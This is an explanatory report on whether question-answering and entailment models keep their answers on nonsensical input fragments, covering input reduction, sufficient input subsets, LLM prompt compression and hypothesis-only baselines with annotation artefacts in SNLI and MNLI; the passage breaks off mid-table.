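# Whether question-answering and textual-entailment models rely on fragments that make no sense to people

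## What would it mean for a model to rely on words that make no sense?

Question-answering models look for the answer to a question in a text, and textual-entailment models judge whether one sentence follows from another. Neural models of both kinds often keep their answer when someone cuts the input down to a few words that people cannot interpret. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, gave a question-answering model a passage in which John Jacob Astor IV invests $100,000 in a new lighting system, but Nikola Tesla spends the money on experiments in Colorado Springs. When asked "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", the model answered "Colorado Springs experiments" with a probability of 0.78. The researchers then left the passage whole and repeatedly deleted the least important word of the question until only "did" remained.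 The model gave the same correct answer, and its probability rose to 0.91.

The leftover "did" is a fragment of the input. It is a constituent only in the loose sense of any piece left after other words are removed. In linguistics, a constituent is a grammatical unit such as a noun phrase, and "Who the defeat the", another leftover from the same study, is not one.

Whether the model ignored the question's meaning depends on what these models have to do and on where the figures 0.78 and 0.91 come from.

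### The two tasks

The Tesla question comes from the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *SQuAD* (2016). It contains 107,785 questions on 536 Wikipedia articles. Paid crowdworkers read a paragraph, wrote up to five questions about it and highlighted the answer to each, so every answer is a span, or continuous stretch, of the passage. For example, one paragraph says that precipitation "falls under gravity", and the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity". A model picks the first and last words of a span rather than composing its own answer. It cannot decline to answer, because the original SQuAD has no unanswerable questions (SQuAD 2.0 later added them).

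In textual entailment, also called natural language inference or NLI, the model gets two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. It takes the premise as true and labels the hypothesis "entailment" if it follows, "contradiction" if the premise rules it out, and "neutral" if neither holds. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced SNLI, the first very large collection, with 570,152 pairs. Its premises are photo captions. For each caption, a crowdworker wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. For example, "A soccer game with multiple males playing" entails "Some men are playing a sport".

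*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduces MNLI, a dataset of 433,000 pairs that applies much the same method to ten genres of American English, including telephone calls, travel guides and fiction. Its labels are human judgements, and people do not always agree. Given "I am a lacto-vegetarian", most annotators called "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy" neutral, but one chose entailment.

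When people write hypotheses to order in this way, they leave annotation artefacts, which are patterns of wording that can give away the label. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) tried to make these patterns less useful. They showed writers a passage and a target label and asked for a hypothesis that a current model would get wrong. Other people then checked the label. For a passage that contrasts melee weapons with ranged ones, one writer wrote "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat". The correct label is contradiction, but the model labelled it entailment. The resulting dataset, ANLI, was collected in three rounds, with writers working against a stronger model in each. A model that scored 91.3% on SNLI scored about 29% on the second and third rounds, where chance is 33%.

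Experimenters who shorten inputs usually cut the question or the hypothesis and leave the passage or premise alone. In SQuAD, there is a good reason for this. The possible answers are the words of the passage, so cutting the passage changes what the model can choose from, as Longpre, Lu and DuBois point out in *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering* (2020). If only the answer were left, the model would have to pick it.

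### How a model arrives at a probability

A neural network turns each word into a list of numbers, a vector, combines the vectors through many layers of arithmetic and ends with one raw score for each possible answer. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities:

P(k) = exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

Here s_k is the score of answer k, and the sum runs over all the possible answers. If entailment, neutral and contradiction score 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model's answer is the one with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. The probabilities must add up to one however odd the input is, so the model gives an answer even to "did". It is surprising, though, that it gives the same answer with no loss of confidence.

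The details differ between three generations of systems. The Tesla model was a recurrent network, which processes a text word by word and keeps a running summary. *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (Chen, Fisch and colleagues, 2017) describes its design, DrQA. The network compresses the question into a single vector, a weighted average over its words, so when "did" is the only word left, the whole vector comes from "did". DrQA also marks each passage word that occurs in the question. It uses the question vector and the marked passage to compute, for each passage word, the probability that the answer starts there and the probability that it ends there. It then picks the span whose start and end probabilities have the highest product.

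Fine-tuned encoders came next. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, first trained a network to fill in hidden words in about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia. They then trained it further, or fine-tuned it, on one labelled task at a time, which gives a separate model for each task. For entailment the fine-tuned model applies softmax to the labels, and for SQuAD to the words of the passage. RoBERTa and XLNet, which appear in many later experiments, follow the same two steps. A group of BERT models working together reached 93.2 on SQuAD, against 91.2 for people. (The measure is F1, which scores the overlap in words between the chosen span and the reference answer.)

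Large language models (LLMs) generate text, and they usually get a task as an instruction, without special training for it. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested eight LLMs on MNLI and ANLI. With the open models, they came close to the older set-up by ending each prompt with a request for one word, "entailment", "neutral" or "contradiction", and taking whichever of the three the model gave the highest probability.

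For free-form answers, "confidence" is a looser term. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes between the probability of the generated words, a percentage that the model states when prompted, and behaviour such as hedging or refusing. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. According to *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), which of these signals looks better for the same answers can change with the method of comparison.

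A model's confidence can differ from its chance of being right. In a calibrated model, for example, answers given with confidence 0.9 are correct nine times in ten. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that the networks of that time were not calibrated. Confidences also can't always be compared across studies. Longpre and colleagues add the start and end scores and apply softmax to whole spans, whereas Feng and colleagues plot the start and end probabilities separately.

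### When does a fragment make no sense to people?

There are two ways to measure whether a fragment is nonsensical to people. One is to give them the fragment and see how far their accuracy falls. The other is to show them the original with two shortened versions, one from the reduction procedure and one with words deleted at random to the same length, and ask which shortened version they prefer. If they choose each about half the time, the reduced fragment looks random to them. Feng and colleagues ran both tests with crowdworkers, using 200 examples per task.

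| Input | People's accuracy, whole | People's accuracy, reduced | Preferred reduced to random |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD question (F1) | 80.6 | 31.7 | 53.7% |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.4% | 27.7% | 42.3% |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.4% | 52.7% | 50.6% |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.2% | 60.6% | 49.9% |

The model's own accuracy on these inputs is 100% by design, because the researchers sampled examples it had got right and the reduction stops before the answer changes. Human accuracy is more informative, and it is less uniform than the word "nonsensical" suggests. It falls sharply on SQuAD and on entailment pairs. It barely falls on neutral pairs, probably because people choose "neutral" when they can't tell. On contradictions, people still get 61% right, far above the one in three expected from guessing.

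Some fragments make sense to people but suggest a different answer from the one the model gives. In one SNLI pair, the premise describes a well-dressed man and woman dancing in the street, and the hypothesis, "Two man is dancing on the street", is reduced to "dancing". A person would most likely call that entailment. The model still predicted contradiction, though in this case its confidence dropped from 0.98 to 0.71.

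Longpre and colleagues repeated the accuracy test on SQuAD with fragments from newer models. People found the exact answer for 32% of BERT's fragments and 26% of XLNet's, compared with 17% of random ones. The figure given for whole questions, 82%, matches the published human score for SQuAD, so it may not have been measured on the same people. Longpre and colleagues describe the gain over random fragments as slight. The estimate is rough, with only 100 examples, but BERT's 15-point gain is hard to dismiss and suggests that some of the fragments carry a little information that people can use.

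People can answer some questions correctly from a few random words left from the question because they still have the passage, and a short passage contains few things worth asking about. In the Tesla passage, these are roughly the year, the sum, the lighting system and the experiments, so someone who saw only "did" could guess the right answer. The fair baseline for "makes no sense" is therefore people's accuracy with random words, which is well above zero.

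### Three claims that the Tesla case runs together

The weakest claim about "did" is that it is sufficient, meaning that the model gives the same answer when "did" is all that remains of the question. The experiment shows this for this question, but the model also had the entire passage. "Did" and the passage are therefore sufficient together, and the passage may be sufficient by itself. Longpre and colleagues found that the most common minimal question on SQuAD, at 40%, was the empty string. In those cases the model needed no word of the question to give the same answer, and it may not have needed "did" either.

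Saying that a model relies on a fragment is a stronger claim, because it means the fragment causes the model's answer to the full input. Deleting the other words cannot show this, because the model no longer sees the full input. The full question contains "Tesla", "Astor" and "money", which all occur in the passage, and DrQA is designed to mark such matches. With "did" alone there are no matches to mark. The model therefore has different information in the two runs and may select the same span for different reasons.

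The model's confidence also shows that the other words affected its calculation, even though they did not change its choice. Its confidence was 0.78 with them and 0.91 without them.

A better test of reliance would keep "did" and change the rest of the question. In the same passage, the answer to "What did Astor want Tesla to develop?" is the lighting system. A model that switched to this answer would be using more than "did", while one that still answered Colorado Springs would be ignoring the changed words.

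A model can also rely on a word that is not enough by itself to produce the model's label. For example, a good entailment model should change its label when "not" is removed from "The man is not sleeping", so it relies on "not", but "not" alone might not produce the original label.

The widest claim is that the model does not understand language. One answer to one broken question is weak evidence for this, because the claim covers what the model can do across many inputs. Even if the model were proven to rely on "did" in this case, that would not show how it handles questions whose answers are harder to guess. The study by Talman and Chatzikyriakidis illustrates the gap between the narrower claims and this one. Most of the eight LLMs they tested keep a good part of their MNLI performance after all nouns are deleted. But the same eight models also correctly labelled 93% to 98% of 148 newly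 written pairs, worded to avoid the best-known giveaways, when the sentences were intact. They conclude that a benchmark score neither confirms nor refutes understanding.

The Tesla model still has a defect in its confidence, which rose when the question was just "did". Anyone who knows English would see that "did" is not a question and become less sure of the answer. A model could have this defect whether it handles whole questions well or badly.

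## How few words can a question or hypothesis keep before the answer changes?

In 2018, Feng and colleagues reduced a question to the single word "did" using a procedure they named input reduction. It repeatedly deletes the word that matters least to the model and stops when the next deletion would change the answer. The study's figures are out of date, because fine-tuned encoders soon overtook the recurrent networks it examined. The procedure is still worth following in detail, because what a leftover word can show depends on how the search chose it.

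### Ranking the words

To find the least important word, the procedure needs a number for each one. Let x be the input and y the answer the model gives to it, and write f(y | x) for the model's confidence in that answer. If x₋ᵢ is the same input without word i, the importance of word i is the confidence that the model loses when the word goes:

g(xᵢ | x) = f(y | x) − f(y | x₋ᵢ)

If removing a word lowers the model's confidence in its original prediction from 0.80 to 0.30, the word has an importance of 0.50. If removing it raises confidence to 0.85, the importance is −0.05, and the word is a better candidate for deletion than one whose removal makes no difference. The formula doesn't use the correct answer, so the procedure preserves the model's original prediction even when it is wrong.

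Researchers had already used this "leave-one-out" measure to explain predictions by highlighting the words with high scores, which mostly looked sensible to people. Feng and colleagues instead removed the words with low scores, which ought to leave the sensible ones. More recently, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, applied a version of the measure to LLMs and found that dropping a word such as "and" can change the next word a model writes.

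The exact calculation is slow, because the model has to run once for every word at every step. Reducing a ten-word question to one word takes 10 + 9 + … + 2 = 54 runs. Feng and colleagues therefore used an approximation based on gradients. A network represents word i as a vector eᵢ, and the gradient of the confidence with respect to eᵢ gives the rate at which confidence changes as each number in the vector changes. One pass forward and one pass backward through the network produce the gradients for all the words at once. The estimated importance is the dot product of the word's vector and its gradient (multiply the matching entries and add up the results):

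g(xᵢ | x) ≈ eᵢ · ∇f(y | x), with the gradient taken at eᵢ

The estimate assumes that confidence changes linearly as the word's vector shrinks to zero. In a real network the change is not linear, and deleting a word also moves the later words forward, whereas setting its vector to zero leaves them in place. But Feng and colleagues report that the approximation picked the same words for removal as the exhaustive calculation, so these errors do not seem to have affected the ranking.

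### Removing them

At each step, the procedure scores the words left in the input, deletes the lowest-scoring one and runs the model again. It has to rescore them each time because a deletion can change the ranking of the remaining words, sometimes drastically. For SQuAD, "the same answer" means exactly the same span of the passage. The model's confidence may fall by any amount as long as the original answer stays in first place. With three entailment labels, confidence could be just over one third.

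Always deleting the least important word can end the shortening too early, when the next deletion changes the answer although a different order of deletions would have removed more words. Feng and colleagues therefore added a beam search, which keeps several partly shortened versions at each step and tries deleting any of the k least important words from each. For an input of L words, they set k to max(1, min(5, L − 3)), so it falls from five for inputs of eight or more words to one for inputs of four or fewer. Wider beams gave comparable results.

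The beam search looks for the shortest fragments, which the researchers call "potentially the most meaningless". A ten-word question has 1,022 possible fragments, not counting the whole question and the empty one. The search shows that at least one very short fragment keeps the answer, but not how many of the others would.

The experiments covered SQuAD, SNLI and VQA, a dataset of short questions about pictures. For each dataset, the researchers removed words from one part of the input and left the other part whole.

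| Dataset | Part cut | Part left whole | Model | Mean length after reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | question | passage | DrQA | 2.27 words |
| SNLI | hypothesis | premise | BiMPM | 1.50 words |
| VQA | question | picture | Show, Ask, Attend and Answer | 2.30 words |

BiMPM is a recurrent network that processes the premise and hypothesis separately and then compares them word by word. The VQA model combines a recurrent network for the question with an image network and uses both to select which regions of the picture to focus on.

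The word counts probably include question marks, which the software treats as separate words, so a typical reduced SQuAD question may have had fewer than two real words. The models' confidence was slightly lower on the reduced inputs than on the originals for SQuAD and SNLI, and higher for VQA.

One possible explanation is that the model can get the answer from the uncut passage, premise or picture alone. But Feng and colleagues mention similar results for sentiment analysis and quiz questions, where the model gets only one text and that text is cut. They give no figures for these tasks.

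### The Broncos question, one word at a time

One SQuAD passage describes where two American football teams prepared for the Super Bowl. The Panthers practised at San Jose State and stayed at the San Jose Marriott, while the Broncos practised at Stanford University and stayed at the Santa Clara Marriott. The question is where the Broncos practised, and DrQA answers "Stanford University" at every step of the reduction. The two probabilities in the table are for the first and last words of that answer. This report adds their product, which DrQA uses to rank spans.

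| Question | First word | Last word | Product | Deleted next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.80 | Broncos |
| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.81 | the |
| Where did practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.80 | for |
| Where did practice the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.82 | Bowl |
| Where did practice the Super? | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 | the |
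| Where did practice Super? | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.84 | Where |
| did practice Super? | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.20 | |

The first deletion, "Broncos", makes the question unanswerable, because the passage names two teams and two places to practise, and nothing left in the question distinguishes between them. (A person who guessed would still be right about half the time.) The model's confidence does not change, and removing "Broncos" affects it less than removing any other word would. Feng and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, since nothing trained the model to lower its confidence when a question stops making sense.

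The next four deletions remove little that a reader would miss. Deleting "Where" then lowers the product from 0.84 to 0.20. Confidence therefore stays high in only six of the seven lines, although the study's caption says it stays high throughout. "Where" tells a reader that the answer is a place, and the model evidently used it for something similar, so its ranking of the words was partly sensible. The deletions left the type of question and the topic of practice in place for a long time, but they removed the one word that separates the two teams.

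### How the fragments looked to people

In the human tests, reduction lowered people's accuracy far more on SQuAD questions and entailment pairs than on contradictions and neutral pairs. The remaining words explain much of the difference. In one contradiction, the premise is about a man in a black shirt playing a guitar, and the hypothesis "the man is wearing a blue shirt" shrinks to "blue". In another, a man is adjusting dials, and the hypothesis shrinks to "sleeping". Given the premise and either word, most people would guess contradiction, as the model did. In an entailment pair, the premise is "trucks racing", and the hypothesis "there are vehicles" shrinks to "are", which gives no reason to choose any label. People's accuracy on entailment pairs fell below the 33% expected from random guessing, as it would if they chose "neutral" when unsure.

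VQA fragments are even easier to understand. "What color is the flower?" becomes "flower?", and "are there any clouds in the sky" becomes "are clouds". Human accuracy fell from 76.11% to 40.60%, but people preferred the reduced question to a randomly cut one of the same length in 61.60% of cases. The split was closer to even on SQuAD and SNLI, but the SNLI comparison is weak. The reduced SNLI hypotheses averaged 1.5 words, so people often had to choose between two single words, and we would expect an even split if neither word was informative.

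Feng and colleagues also tested 50 reduced SNLI inputs from each class, all produced with BiMPM, on the Decomposable Attention Model, which has a different design. It predicted the same label 81.3% of the time, so the fragments can't be accidents of one network's weights. Both networks had presumably learned from the same SNLI pairs, though, and may have picked up the same associations, such as one between "sleeping" and contradiction. There is no matching figure for random words, so it is unclear how much of the 81.3% depends on the reduction procedure.

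### Keeping the confidence as well as the answer

Input reduction would accept a fragment on which the model is barely sure of its answer. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, set a stricter condition. They choose a threshold τ and look for a "sufficient input subset", a set of words S for which

f(x_S) ≥ τ

where x_S is the input with all the other words masked. No smaller part of S may reach the threshold. Once the method has found one such set, it masks that too and searches the remaining words for another, until what is left no longer reaches τ. The result is a list of separate fragments, each of which is enough by itself.

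The search resembles input reduction but continues past the first failure. It repeatedly masks the least important word until none are left, then restores the words in reverse order until confidence reaches τ. Carter and colleagues do this because confidence can dip below the threshold and later recover, as they show for an image of a handwritten 9 with a threshold of 0.7. Stopping at the first dip would have kept far more of the image than necessary, with no gain in confidence. So input reduction may sometimes overstate how many words a model needs, although its beam search makes this less likely. Even the full search guarantees only that removing any single word from the final set would drop confidence below τ. A smaller set that the search never tried could still exist.

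Input reduction deletes words, whereas Carter and colleagues replace each masked word with the average of all the word vectors in the vocabulary. They also tried deleting words, using a vector of zeros, and using the symbol that pads short texts, but each of these changed the predictions more than the average vector did. Deleting a word therefore does more than withhold its information from the model, and some of the effects of input reduction may come from the unnatural shape of the shortened sentence.

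The method returns no fragment if the fully masked input already reaches the threshold, because the model would make the same decision by default. This might be true of many SQuAD questions, since Longpre and colleagues found that an empty question was often enough to get the same answer. For these questions, "no fragment" would be a more accurate result than "did", which suggests that the word has some special effect on the model.

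Carter and colleagues' text experiment used beer reviews, not question answering or entailment. A recurrent network predicted an aroma rating between 0 and 1 from each review. With a threshold of 0.85 for a strongly positive rating, the median fragment contained 3.9% of the review and the longest 17.3%. When they ranked the words only once, by leave-one-out importance, the median rose to 5.1%, so rescoring the words after each removal makes the fragments shorter.

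Most of these fragments are easy to understand. Positive ones include "smell amazing wonderful" and "grapefruit mango pineapple", and negative ones include "awful" and "vomit", though "rice rice" was also enough for a bad rating. Cutting a text to a few words therefore doesn't always produce nonsense. Single words often show a reviewer's opinion, but the meaning of a question depends on how its words fit together, so a question loses more of its meaning when words are removed.

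Carter and colleagues also trained a convolutional network that predicted the ratings about as accurately, but fragments from either network usually failed to reach the threshold in the other. This is compatible with the 81.3% that Feng and colleagues report for SNLI, because their second model only had to choose the same one of three labels, which is much easier than reproducing a strong prediction.

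### Shortening prompts for large language models

Recent work on shortening inputs mostly aims to save money and time, because LLM providers charge by the token (a word or part of a word) and long prompts are slow. None of the 2025 and 2026 studies described here deletes words from an LLM's question one by one until the answer changes, so they provide no modern equivalent of the 2.27 words for SQuAD. They do show which parts of a prompt can be removed, and the results differ greatly between worked examples and questions.

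The method most similar to input reduction is delta debugging, which *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour, 2026) adapts from software testing. In software testing, it shrinks an input that makes a program fail to the smallest one that still makes it fail. The algorithm splits the text into pieces and tests whether any piece alone gives the same result. If none does, it tries removing each piece in turn, then repeats the process with smaller pieces. It stops when removing any remaining piece would change the result. It needs only the model's output, not its confidence or gradients, so it also works on models that people can use but not inspect.

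Alfageeh and colleagues applied it to a single prompt of 1,749 characters, which contains instructions and a worked example of turning a request for a Python function into numbered requirements and a logical formula. They did not shorten the new requests that the model had to convert. They counted a deletion as harmless only if the model still produced the same formulas for those requests, and did so again when asked a second time.

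Across six open models and two randomness settings, an average of 65.3% of the characters could be removed, ranging from 38.4% for Mistral-Small-24B to 87.3% for Llama-3.3-70B. Explanatory prose was removed first, along with notes on how one request related to the next, which lost 72.6% of their characters. Labels such as "P1" and "C1" and the text of the requirements survived more often. The remaining text is not normal English, but its purpose is fairly clear because it still shows the format of the answer. The answer's content came from the new requests, which were left intact. The result is therefore evidence that worked examples contain a lot of filler, at least in this one prompt.

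The shortened examples often worked on other models too. With randomness off, 22 of the 30 tests of one model's example on another model gave usable output, and those outputs matched the expected requirements 78.1% of the time on average. The most heavily shortened examples transferred less well. Llama-3.3-70B still worked with about 29 tokens, but the other models averaged less than 50% on the same text.

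Another approach is to rewrite the prompt. In *Prompt Minimization*, Juston, Karim and colleagues (2026) had LLMs condense 60 open-ended prompts averaging 128 words. The new versions were 4% to 25% as long as the originals, depending on the model and method. At 4%, an average prompt would be about five words long. But the condensed prompts are short requests in natural language, and the rewriting model can choose new words to sum up the old ones, whereas input reduction can only keep words that were already there.

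Juston and colleagues used BERTScore, a similarity measure based on word vectors, to judge whether the outputs stayed the same, and obtained averages of 0.88 to 0.90. But a high BERTScore is weak evidence that two texts mean the same thing. In *CAVEWOMAN*, Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026) compared answers that LLMs wrote freely with answers the same models wrote in a clipped style. The average BERTScore was 0.858, yet more than half of the pairs failed a test of whether each answer entailed the other.

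When the cuts reach the task itself, the type of task becomes important. Raiyan, Ishmam and colleagues (2025), in *FRUGALPROMPT*, used a small BERT model to score each token of the input and kept a fixed share of the highest-scoring ones in their original order. In their illustration, "The movie was good, and I liked it very much" becomes "movie good liked much", which anyone can understand. With one of their two scoring methods, Llama-3 70B had the following accuracies:

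| Tokens kept | Classification | Question answering | Mathematical reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95.3% | 87.4% | 91.9% |
| 80% | 94.8% | 86.2% | 66.9% |
| 60% | 94.3% | 83.8% | 36.2% |
| 50% | 93.8% | 81.6% | 23.1% |

With half the tokens removed, a model classifies text almost as well as before and keeps much of its accuracy in question answering, but its accuracy in mathematical reasoning falls sharply. Raiyan and colleagues suggest that these differences may arise partly because the model had already seen some test questions in training, since a model needs fewer words to recognise a question it remembers.

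They also offer a mathematical reason why the damage can grow faster than the number of deletions. Suppose that removing one token i adds at most C·sᵢ to the model's error, where sᵢ is the token's score, and that removing any two tokens together adds at most γ beyond their separate effects. Removing q tokens then adds at most

C · Σ sᵢ + (γ / 2) · q(q − 1)

The second term counts pairs of deleted tokens. Ten deletions make 45 pairs and twenty make 190, however well the single tokens are ranked. The formula gives an upper limit but doesn't show how close a real model comes to it. It is consistent with the difference between a film review, where most words could be deleted separately or together without changing the answer, and an arithmetic problem, where each number matters only in combination with the others.

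Adeyemi and colleagues removed words from questions by word class and tested eight LLMs on what was left. On primary-school maths problems, GPT-5.4 solved 90.8% of the originals and 82.8% when articles, prepositions, conjunctions and similar words were removed. It solved 41.5% with only nouns, verbs and numbers left, and 18.9% with only nouns and numbers. On multiple-choice science questions, the same cuts lowered its accuracy from 90.5% to 56.1%, 24.5% and 12.7%, respectively.

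These drops overstate how often the models chose a different answer. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so a score of 12.7% means that many replies contained no answer the scoring program could find, which counted as wrong. The maximum reply length also shrank at each level, from 400 tokens to 150 for nouns and numbers. DrQA had to pick a span even when the question was reduced to "did", but an LLM can reply without answering, by asking what the user means or writing something else.

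The same study also tested LLMLingua-2, a compressor trained to delete tokens from prompts. Its developers had reported about 79% accuracy on the maths problems when it shortened worked examples. When Adeyemi and colleagues used it on the questions themselves and kept about half the tokens, three LLMs scored 20% to 35%. When it deleted fewer tokens, one of them, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 66%, compared with 77.4% on whole questions.

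In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, uses four for muffins and sells the rest at $2 each, which makes $18. The shortened version begins "Janet ducks lay 16 eggs. eats three breakfast bakes muffins" and ends with "dollars?". It is readable, but it omits the number of eggs used for muffins, so a careful reader would now calculate $26. A model that gives a different answer here has responded sensibly to a different problem. DrQA, by contrast, kept the same answer after the question lost "Broncos", the word that determined the correct answer.

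## Can a model judge entailment without seeing the premise?

Input reduction kept the whole premise and cut the hypothesis to a word or two. A partial-input test can instead withhold the premise and keep the whole hypothesis. The hypothesis is still a normal sentence, but nobody can tell whether it follows from a premise they haven't seen. "A man is sleeping" could be an entailment, a contradiction or neither, depending on the caption that serves as its premise. In 2018, however, researchers found that a simple classifier could label about two thirds of SNLI hypotheses correctly without seeing the captions.

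### Training on hypotheses alone

A hypothesis-only classifier is an ordinary entailment model that never receives a premise, either in training or in testing. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) describes a recent version built on ELECTRA, a pre-trained encoder similar to BERT. It produces probabilities for the three labels in the same way as a model that sees both sentences. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss, which for one example is

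Loss = −log p(correct label)

With natural logarithms, giving the correct label a probability of 0.9 costs 0.11, and giving it one third costs 1.10.

If the hypotheses held no information about their labels, P(label | hypothesis) would equal P(label) for every hypothesis. A classifier that sees only the hypothesis could then do no better than always choosing the most common label. The right baseline for "chance" is therefore the accuracy of that strategy, which is 34.3% on SNLI because the three labels are almost equally common. A classifier that reliably beats this baseline on new hypotheses must be using something in them that varies with the label.

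In SNLI, a caption alone can't predict the label, because for every caption, workers wrote one hypothesis per label. Any success without the captions must therefore come from how people wrote the hypotheses. That success shows that the dataset contains cues to the label, but not whether a model trained on whole pairs uses them.

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) used fastText, a basic text classifier that counts words and pairs of neighbouring words. Without seeing the premises, it labelled 67.0% of SNLI hypotheses correctly. On MNLI it scored 53.9% on the genres it had trained on and 52.3% on new ones, against baselines of about 35%.

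These scores do not mean that cues give away two thirds of SNLI, because some of the correct answers are lucky guesses. Suppose that a share q of the hypotheses contained a cue that settled the label, and that the classifier guessed the rest. Its accuracy would be

q + (1 − q) / 3

Suppose some hypotheses contain a cue that gives away the label, and the model guesses at random among three labels for the rest. An accuracy of 67% would then mean that about half of the hypotheses contain such a cue, and 53.9% would mean that about 31% do. Real cues are less clear-cut, so more hypotheses probably contain a cue, but a weaker one.

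In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) used a recurrent network to run the same kind of test on ten datasets. The MNLI figures are for the matched-genre development set.

| Dataset | Where the hypotheses came from | Hypothesis-only accuracy | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | crowdworkers | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MNLI | crowdworkers | 55.5% | 35.5% |
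| SPR | templates filled in by software | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| SciTail | science questions and their answers | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| JOCI | text-generating software | 62.6% | 57.3% |
| FN+ | premises with a word replaced | 61.1% | 57.5% |
| ADD-1 | premises with an adjective added or removed | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| SICK | premises changed by rules | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| DPR | premises with a pronoun filled in | 50.0% | 50.0% |
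| MPE | simplified photo captions | 42.4% | 42.4% |

The classifier beat the baseline on six datasets. On the other four it assigned every hypothesis the most common label, which gave 85.3% accuracy on ADD-1. The gain was largest on SNLI and also large on MNLI, so asking people to write hypotheses does seem to create cues. Cues can also arise when software generates the hypotheses. On SPR, which was built that way, the classifier gained 21 points and beat the best published result (80.6%) for models that saw both sentences.

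In FN+, the cue seems to be bad grammar. Some of its non-entailed hypotheses came from replacing one word with an unsuitable one, which can produce sentences like "That is the way the system creations". In samples that Poliak and colleagues checked by hand, 88% of the hypotheses the classifier had correctly labelled as entailed were grammatical, compared with 20% of those it had correctly labelled as not entailed.

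### From the instruction to the telltale word

SNLI's instructions told annotators to write a true sentence (entailment), a possible one (neutral) and a false one (contradiction) for each caption. Gururangan and colleagues give an example in which the caption describes a woman who sells bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock. The entailment refers only to "at least three people" on the dock. In the neutral sentence, the woman sells the sticks "to help provide for her family", and in the contradiction she "is not taking money" for them.

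All three labels are correct. The entailment leaves out details, the neutral sentence adds a motive the caption doesn't mention, and the contradiction denies part of the caption with "not". These are quick ways to follow the instruction for almost any photo, so a worker with many captions has good reason to keep using them.

Negation shows most clearly how such a habit becomes a cue. A worker who has to write something false about "A boy in a large pool" can write "Nobody is in a pool", an example from *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025). A sentence that begins with "Nobody" contradicts most captions about people but rarely follows from one, because captions describe who is in the photo. The word therefore collects under one label. How strongly it points to that label is a matter of counting:

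p(label | word) = count(word, label) / count(word)

Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, counted words in part of SNLI's training data. "Nobody" occurred 592 times, 93% of them in contradictions. "Sleeping" occurred 1,747 times, 84% of them in contradictions, because most photos show people doing something that a sleeping person can't do. A classifier that sees only the hypothesis "The man is sleeping" will therefore usually be right if it answers "contradiction". "Sleeping" was also one of the single words left when Feng and colleagues reduced contradictory hypotheses.

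Some words also appear mostly with one of the other two labels. In the same count, 92% of the uses of "least", as in "at least three people", were in entailed hypotheses, and 88% of the uses of "winning" were in neutral ones. A photo may show a race, but its caption often leaves out who is ahead.

However, no single word explains the classifier's score of 67%. Gururangan and colleagues list the five words most closely tied to contradiction in SNLI, and none of them appears in more than 3.2% of contradictions, so the classifier has to combine many small cues. A classifier could also use length. Half of the hypotheses with 12 or more words are neutral, probably because adding detail makes a sentence longer, while 60% of entailments have seven words or fewer.

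Some of the cues may come from the instructions. SNLI's guidelines gave workers the example "Two dogs are running through a field", with the entailment "There are animals outdoors" and the neutral sentence "Some puppies are running to catch a stick". "Animal" and "outdoors" are among the five words most closely associated with entailment in the dataset, and purpose clauses such as "to catch a stick" are typical of neutral hypotheses. Gururangan and colleagues think the example influenced the workers. That is plausible, but they did not compare these workers with others who saw a different example, and photos of dogs in fields would have led some people to write "animals outdoors" anyway.

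### When a language model writes the hypotheses

LLMs are cheaper and faster than crowdworkers, so researchers increasingly use them to write datasets. Proebsting and Poliak tested whether datasets written this way are free of the cues. They gave GPT-4, Llama-2 70B and Mistral 7B the same instructions that SNLI's workers received and had each model write new hypotheses for SNLI captions, which produced 133,629 training pairs per model. BERT, trained on the hypotheses alone, scored between 86% and 96% on the three new datasets, compared with 72% on the matching part of SNLI. By the formula above, this is as if cues determined the label for 79% to 94% of the new hypotheses.

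Poor labels don't explain this. When the researchers checked 300 GPT-4 pairs by hand, they agreed with 94.3% of the labels, slightly more than for SNLI (92.7%). The hypotheses were correct but repetitive. The phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs more than 10,000 times in the GPT-4 data, and "sitting on a bench" occurs about as often in Mistral's. If the three labels are equally common, about a third of GPT-4's contradictions mention swimming.

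The table gives some of the telltale words, with the share of each word's uses that fall under the label.

| Label | SNLI | GPT-4 | Llama-2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Humans (95%) | outdoors (97%) | outdoors (93%) |
| Neutral | winning (88%) | friends (94%) | practicing (86%) |
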